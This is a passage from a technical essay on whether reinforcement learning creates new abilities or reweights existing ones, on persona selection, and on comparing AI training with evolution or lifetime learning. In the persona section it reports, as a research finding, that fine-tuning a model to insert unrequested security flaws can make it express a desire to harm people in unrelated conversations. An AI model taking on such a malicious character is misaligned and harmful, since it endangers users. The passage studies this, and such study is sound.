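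At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] must have the same value for every answer the original model could give. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that we then scale the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose β is 0.1, one answer has a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. If the rewarded answer starts with a probability of 0.001, its weight becomes 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, while the others keep a total weight of 0.999. Its probability rises to about 0.96. If it starts at one in a million, its probability reaches only about 0.02, and if it starts at zero, it stays at zero.

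This formula has the form of one round of selection, with exp(r(y)/β) as the fitness of each answer. If action probabilities follow the earlier equation for reward learning in animals for a time t, with fixed rewards, they reach the values the formula gives when β = 1/(ηt), so a weaker penalty is like a longer period of learning.

Real training only approximates the formula, because all the answers depend on the same parameters and the model learns only from answers it writes. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, but an answer with a probability of one in a billion is unlikely to turn up in a few million attempts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a case like this, with problems that chained four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3 per cent. Training first on examples of such chains brought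 accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50.

### Counting successes over many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning does more than make existing answers more common. They gave models k attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure, called pass@k, can reveal rare successes. For example, a model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

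With one attempt at each problem, models did better after reinforcement learning than before it. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up with the trained models and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

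A model's average success rate can rise while the number of problems it can solve falls. Suppose that before training it solves each of two problems on 5 per cent of attempts, and that after training it solves the first on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

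The reweighting formula doesn't predict this loss, because under it the probability of a correct answer rises for every training question. Yet in one run by Yue and colleagues, the success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of those problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. This may be because the model uses the same parameters for different problems, so a change that helps with one can hurt with another.

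Some successes over many attempts could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The original model solved 25 of these problems, and its reasoning was correct at least once for 24 of them. It also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although this test used only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original models. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems a model could solve.

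A model's rare success on a problem doesn't show that it has a reliable method it seldom uses. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 63 per cent of the time. It will get all ten right in about 1 per cent of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it will succeed in about 90 per cent of attempts. A model that has a perfect method but uses it only 1 per cent of the time could improve as much by learning to use it 90 per cent of the time. Pass@k can't distinguish these cases, though we would more naturally say that training improved an ability in the first and selected an existing one in the second.

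### Putting known skills together

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning can create new skills by combining old ones. They first taught a model to predict what various functions do to a string of letters. One function might reverse the string and another might repeat its last letter, so applying them in that order to "abc" gives "cbaa". Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions then taught the model to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

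In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that practicing the functions separately did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only for tasks on which the original model already does well when given many attempts.

In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills through reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Their training had left out such problems, so this result agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found when the model practiced functions separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combining them.

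The model also has to know the separate skills first. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented biographies and asked models questions that required both a memorized fact and a fact in the supplied text. Models fine-tuned directly on such questions reached 90 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of question but only 18 per cent on those involving relations absent from the training questions. Models did much better on the unfamiliar questions if they first learned the two skills separately and then practiced combining them through reinforcement learning. Without both skills, reinforcement learning mostly amplified what the models could already do.

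Some combinations are harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on the Countdown puzzle mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeper, lopsided ones, such as a − (b × (c + d)). The models also solved puzzles with expression shapes that were absent from training.

The model could already practice parts of each of these skills. When a task needed a different kind of solution, reinforcement learning did much worse. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects and could combine what they had learned about different kinds of motion. But they almost always failed on qualitatively new cases, such as objects whose paths repeat perfectly.

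### Controlling what the model already knew

*ProRL* (2025) claims that longer reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the original model fails even when sampled many times. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) cite this claim in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, but point out that it is usually unclear whether a trained model's new behavior was absent from the original, merely rare, or already present in the pretraining data. So they pretrained a small model themselves.

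Their model rewrites strings of letters. If its rules change "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", it can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Pretraining used random chains of single steps, some of which shortened the string while others lengthened it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter. The harder problems needed too many single steps to fit within the 256-token limit, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

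At each of the two hardest levels, the pretrained model failed all 16 problems, with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The original probability of success may still have been above zero, because 16,384 failures in a row at one level are compatible with a success rate of about one in 5,500, which the reweighting formula with β = 0.1 could raise to 80 per cent.

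The individual steps are more informative. The model first improved at the single steps it had learned in pretraining. Valid shortcuts became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most shortcuts were ones the model had used earlier in training. The model seems to have found shortcuts by chance, kept those that earned reward, and used them on harder problems.

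This is cumulative selection in Neander's sense, except that it acts on one model's answers. The reweighting formula with a fixed π₀ describes only one round of training. Each round can make new answers common enough for the next round to reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore reweight existing answers in every round and still produce an ability that was practically absent at the start.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that fine-tunes the model on its own successful answers and ignores the failures. With that method, the model improved faster at first but soon stopped improving. It found some valid shortcuts and many invalid ones. Suppose an invalid step appears in one of four successful answers and three of four failed ones. Copying the successes teaches the model the invalid step, whereas GRPO discourages it because it is more common among the failures.

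Pretraining also affected which shortcuts the model could find. Models rarely learned these shortcuts if pretraining contained few runs of consecutive shortening steps, even when it contained as many shortening steps in total as the pretraining of a model that did learn them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which also controlled pretraining, found that models needed some early exposure to rare contexts before they could generalize to them.

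With a limit above 256 tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of the harder problems one step at a time, so reinforcement learning may have given it a faster method rather than the ability to solve a new kind of problem. Still, in a test with a larger language model, the model learned a rule for simplifying logical circuits that its earlier fine-tuning had never demonstrated and its reinforcement learning had never required. It applied this rule correctly in seven of nine circuits.

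In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a clearer case of selection. They taught a model arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards from the start, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the end, which suits the second.

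| Strategies in the worked examples | Accuracy on short problems before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on longer problems after it |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model that had learned both strategies used them at random until reinforcement learning trained it to match the strategy to the problem. The researchers knew the candidate strategies in advance, and selection among them explains most of the improvement. The model also became more accurate when it used the right strategy, which selection doesn't explain.

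Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge, but they trained for only 500 to 1,000 steps. In the string experiment, valid shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 steps. The models and tasks were different, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but a short run could miss an ability that takes many steps to build.

### Selecting a character

Later training might also select among the characters that a model can imitate. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting what different people would write. In their view, later training picks out and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

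In the strictest version of this idea, which they think is probably too strong, fine-tuning works like updating a belief about who is speaking:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) · P(answer | character).

This has the same form as the reweighting formula. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the Assistant being helpful and 1 per cent to it being malicious. Suppose also that a helpful character would put an unrequested security flaw into a program in 0.1 per cent of cases, and a malicious one in 20 per cent. A single training example with such a flaw then raises the probability of malice from 1 to 67 per cent. If the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters might well have supplied it, and the probability would hardly change.

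Real models behave somewhat like this. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues also cite research on a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls this harmful behavior. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning drew on something the model had already learned.

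They are less sure how much of later training this explains. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes, and another in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may overestimate how much training reuses existing features.

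Marks and colleagues compare the reuse of characters to the evolution of vertebrate forelimbs, in which the same basic bones adapted to different uses. This comparison fits refining a character better than picking one out, because the bones in the forelimb had to change shape before bats could fly.

### Answers, characters and circuits

The reinforcement learning experiments examined what models wrote. Yue and Cheng and their colleagues looked at whole answers, Krishnamurthy and colleagues at strategies, and Abdulsalam and colleagues at individual steps. The evidence about personas concerns characters, although some of it comes from features inside the network. None of these studies directly tested whether training selected among circuits. When a model learns to work backwards on the right problems, it may be using an existing circuit more often, or training may have rebuilt the circuits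 it uses for both strategies.

Tests of whether fine-tuning is lazy come closer to answering this. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) reports such tests on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning was often close to lazy when the task was phrased as filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for example, the model might complete "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible".

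Fine-tuning may hardly change a model's parameters when the task resembles pretraining. If a model has learned to fill in blanks and the new task is also posed as filling in blanks, its answers may already be nearly right. If the engineer instead adds a new output layer with random values, the model's first answers are much further from correct. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that fine-tuning is not always lazy, but shows that engineers can keep it close to lazy by penalizing changes to the pretrained parameters.

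Even lazy fine-tuning can give a model a new ability by combining features it already has. But the tasks that Malladi and colleagues studied were much simpler than those in the reinforcement learning experiments, so we can't assume that long reinforcement learning is lazy too.

The penalty in the reweighting formula limits how much the model's answers change, not how much its parameters do, so it doesn't make fine-tuning lazy either. A model could stay close to its original answers on the training questions even if training had rebuilt the circuits that produce them.

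## Whether AI training resembles evolution or a lifetime of learning

People arguing about AI often compare the whole of training either to the evolution of a species or to what one animal learns during its life. An induction head is like an inherited organ such as the eye under the first comparison, and more like a learned skill such as reading under the second.

### Matching the parts

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes illustrates the evolutionary comparison with a network that learns to play Pac-Man. The trained network takes the screen as input and chooses moves. A second algorithm, probably gradient descent, edits the network so that it plays better, much as natural selection edited the brain through the genome. Byrnes suggests that the most explicit version of this comparison is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger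 and colleagues (2019).

As Byrnes defines it, the comparison with evolution implies that gradient descent does most of the design work, rather than adjusting a few settings in a design that people understand. It also implies that the finished network can work without further gradient descent, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution.

Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares human learning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its parameters. He thinks this explains why training looks inefficient compared with human learning. Pretraining uses far more text than anyone could read, but evolution also needed the experience of a vast number of ancestors. A trained model can often learn a task from a few examples, as a person can.

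Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, and training to learning within a lifetime. The trained network then corresponds to how an adult thinks and acts, and the engineers take the place of evolution. If we fill in the other parts, the two comparisons look roughly like this:

| In biology | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | The parameters | The architecture and training code |
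| Variation | No clear counterpart | The different designs that engineers try |
| Inheritance | Each update starts from the previous parameters | Engineers reuse code in the next model |
| Environment | The training data and the loss | The training data and the loss |
| One lifetime | The model responding to one prompt | One training run |

The comparison with evolution is imperfect because an ordinary training run has only one network, so it lacks the variation among individuals that natural selection acts on. The genome is another point of difference. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) say that gradient descent and natural selection have much in common, because both blindly adjust internal parameters to produce some outward behavior. ("Blindly" can only mean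 without foresight here, because gradient descent calculates the direction of each change.) But they stress that natural selection has to build a whole brain from a small genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly.

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, which could fit into 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's language models, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a thousand times as much. Buckman mentions this kind of mismatch as a weakness of his comparison. A reader of his post replied that the part of the network that matters is probably much smaller. That fits the pruning experiments, but even if engineers could remove 90 per cent of Llama's parameters, the rest would still take up about a hundred times as much space as the genome.

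Yudkowsky and Soares guess that natural selection was limited to compact tricks because it had less capacity, whereas gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns. Llama can also perform only about 500 sequential steps per token, since it has 126 layers with about four steps each. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suspect that the language models of 2024 consisted mostly of fairly shallow patterns, along with some deeper structures. They call this a wild guess, and add that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow. Gradient descent can still find compact rules despite its greater capacity. An induction head, for example, can copy sequences of random tokens that the model has never seen.

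Comparing training to a lifetime of learning has different problems. Evolution has already shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, while a new network's parameters are usually random. People also keep learning, whereas engineers usually stop changing a network's parameters before they release it. Byrnes points out that people update their ideas even while working on a single question, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do so only within its prompt.

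The amount of language used in training also seems closer to evolution than to a lifetime of learning. Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, imagines a line of parents and children going back 100,000 years. If each generation hears 20,000 words a day, the line hears 730 billion words. At the same rate, a single person hears about 146 million words by age 20. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, and later models have trained on trillions.

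But those words could influence the genome only through natural selection, by affecting who survived and had children, and 100,000 years is about 4,000 generations. A language model in pretraining gets an error signal from almost every token. Similar amounts of data can therefore leave very different amounts of detail in the genome and in the model.

### What a generation leaves behind

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the evolutionary comparison because evolution keeps so little of what animals learn. He was responding to the idea that AI systems might suddenly become much more capable, as humans did, but his argument is also about how learned mechanisms accumulate:

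1. The animals of one generation learn throughout their lives, taking many billions of learning steps between them.
2. They die, and what they learned is lost.
3. Differences in reproduction slightly change which genes are common in the next generation.
4. The next generation has to start learning again, with only those slightly different genes to build on.
5. Gradient descent doesn't delete the network after billions of steps and start a new one, so each update builds on what the network has already learned.

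Humans partly avoid the loss in step 2 through culture. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning reaches the next generation, he calculates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The estimate is very rough because it treats one update in a brain as worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. Still, it explains how human abilities could grow quickly without much change in the brain once people could pass on what they had learned.

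To train the earlier two-weight network the way evolution shapes animals, we would let its weights rise from 0.5 to 1, then delete them and start again from perhaps 0.5001. Midler and Pan Vazquez evolved their networks in a similar way.

Buckman could answer that some learning does disappear. A model that learns an invented word from a prompt normally retains no trace of it in the next conversation. But Pope is right that the proportions are very different. If pretraining passages are 8,000 tokens long, each of these "lifetimes" has at most 8,000 steps, compared with 1.2 billion for a person.

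Reinforcement learning can involve much longer answers, with a single reward at the end. That looks more like evolution, which depends on how many offspring an animal leaves. But the training update can change the probability of each token in the answer. A useful step the model found along the way can therefore become more likely next time, whereas a useful skill an animal learns doesn't get encoded in its genes.

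Pope acknowledges that engineers train each new AI from scratch, so learning is lost between models. He thinks this loss matters much less than the loss between generations of animals, partly because each new leading model uses far more computation than the last. The engineers also keep their code and data, so by Byrnes's comparison, something like culture passes from one model to the next.

### What the mathematical likeness leaves undecided

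Another reply to Pope is that training can be compared to evolution because selection and gradient descent follow the same slope. Buckman notes that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness. This is correct within limits, as the equivalence proofs for small mutations showed.

The answer depends on what is moving along the slope. Grimmer also derives a gradient rule from mutation and selection, but he applies it to changes between training runs. He calls an ordinary update "ontogenic", because it belongs to the development of one network, and a change between runs "phylogenic", because it is like a change between generations. If L is a measure of success and θₙ the parameters after n updates, a phylogenic change might improve

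M = Σₙ L(θₙ).

Here M adds up the network's success throughout a training run, so it is higher for starting points and learning rules that let a network learn quickly. Grimmer derives this sum from a simple model of childhood, in which every failure at a task carries some risk of death.

Grimmer and Buckman both relate evolution to gradients, but Grimmer compares ordinary training to an individual's development, while Buckman compares it to evolution. We can't tell from the mathematics which is right, because the same rule could change either a trained network or the conditions in which a new one starts to learn. The online post *natural selection vs gradient descent* makes a similar distinction. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting state and its way of learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a way of learning, which engineers choose.

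### Does each change have to be useful by itself?

Evolution and gradient descent supposedly differ in how they build complex mechanisms. In *The Wonder of Evolution*, Yudkowsky describes evolution as unable to plan simultaneous changes. If a mechanism needs two new parts and neither is useful alone, natural selection does not favor the first. Gradient descent changes every parameter at once, so it might seem able to build both parts together.

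However, a gradient step can't plan either. A small step lowers the loss by about η times a sum of squares, one for each parameter. None of these squares is negative, so each parameter's change, made alone, would lower the loss or leave it about the same. In the two-weight network, changing one weight from 0.5 to 0.5375 lowers the loss by 0.0139. Changing both lowers it by 0.0284, about 2 per cent more than twice that amount. The step makes many changes that are each useful alone, rather than finding a combination that is useful only as a whole.

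As the two-weight network showed, gradient descent can still grow two parts that depend on each other if both start slightly above zero. It has more trouble if the parts also do harm. Suppose two parts have strengths a and b, neither of which can go below zero, and the loss is

½(1 − ab)² + 0.1(a + b).

The second term might represent interference with other parts of the network. The loss is 0.5 when both parts are absent and 0.2 when both are at full strength. But if both start at 0.05, raising either one slightly increases the loss, so gradient descent shrinks them to zero. If both start above a threshold of about 0.1, at 0.2 for example, the benefit of raising either one outweighs the penalty, and they grow together.

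Starting from 0.05, a mutation could raise a to 1 in a single jump, which small gradient steps can't do. This would increase the loss from 0.508 to 0.556, so selection would tend to remove the mutation. But if it survived by chance for long enough, a second mutation that raised b would be very useful. Evolution therefore depends less on each step being useful than the original claim suggests, since neutral and even slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread by luck.

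Useful mutations also often disappear by chance. In a large population of organisms with one parent each, a new mutation that increases the number of offspring by 1 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population. Otherwise, it usually disappears while it is still rare. Gradient descent can act on billions of such small advantages in one update, though natural selection can also improve many parts at once, especially in species that reproduce sexually.

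In real training, a large learning rate, noise from the choice of examples, or momentum from earlier updates can carry the parameters across a small rise in the loss. A network with billions of parameters may also have many starting points for a mechanism, some of them above the dividing line. These are reasons to expect gradient descent to build some mechanisms that evolution would reach slowly or not at all, even though gradient descent also depends on local improvement.

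Grokking is not an exception in Varma and colleagues' account, even though the network does better on new examples only after a long delay. They argue that weight decay already favors the generalizing circuit during that delay, so the circuit's growth is useful by the measure that training uses.

### When a comparison counts as evidence

Researchers who study the inside of networks often make a more modest comparison to evolution. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, points out that simple training algorithms produce intricate mechanisms, much as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. The paper reports, for example, that when one of Anthropic's models adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another computes the last digit.

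The comparison with evolution helps a reader see why a network might need studying in this way, even though engineers wrote its training code. The evidence for the two pathways came from tracing which features influenced which others, and from changing features to see how the model's output changed. The result would be just as well supported if training had nothing else in common with evolution.

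We can infer something about training from a fact about evolution only if we have some reason to think the same cause is at work in both. Pope illustrates this with an imaginary company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from its explosions, even though they also build cars. Grimmer similarly argues that a submarine is a poor model of a fish, though both move underwater. A biologist who wants to know how a certain fin evolved might instead build robot fish and expose their fins to similar pressures.

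The need for small improvements carries over from evolution to training fairly well, because we can derive it from the gradient step itself. The narrow limit on how much a genome can store does not carry over, because a network has no such limit. The random starting weights and local updates give us some reason to compare training with learning in the brain, as argued by a commenter on the post *the evolution argument sucks*, who also thinks that experiments on language models are more relevant than either comparison.

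*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists findings about AI that the evolutionary comparison might have led us to expect. One is that people who design inputs to fool a network can usually defeat its defenders, a parallel to the arms races common in evolution. But arms races also occur elsewhere, such as between burglars and locksmiths. A prediction supports the claim that gradient descent resembles natural selection only if it depends on something that the two share and that most other kinds of competition or learning lack.

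For many questions about mechanisms, we can examine the network itself instead of relying on either analogy. Hoogland and colleagues did this when they found early signs of the two halves of an induction circuit working together.
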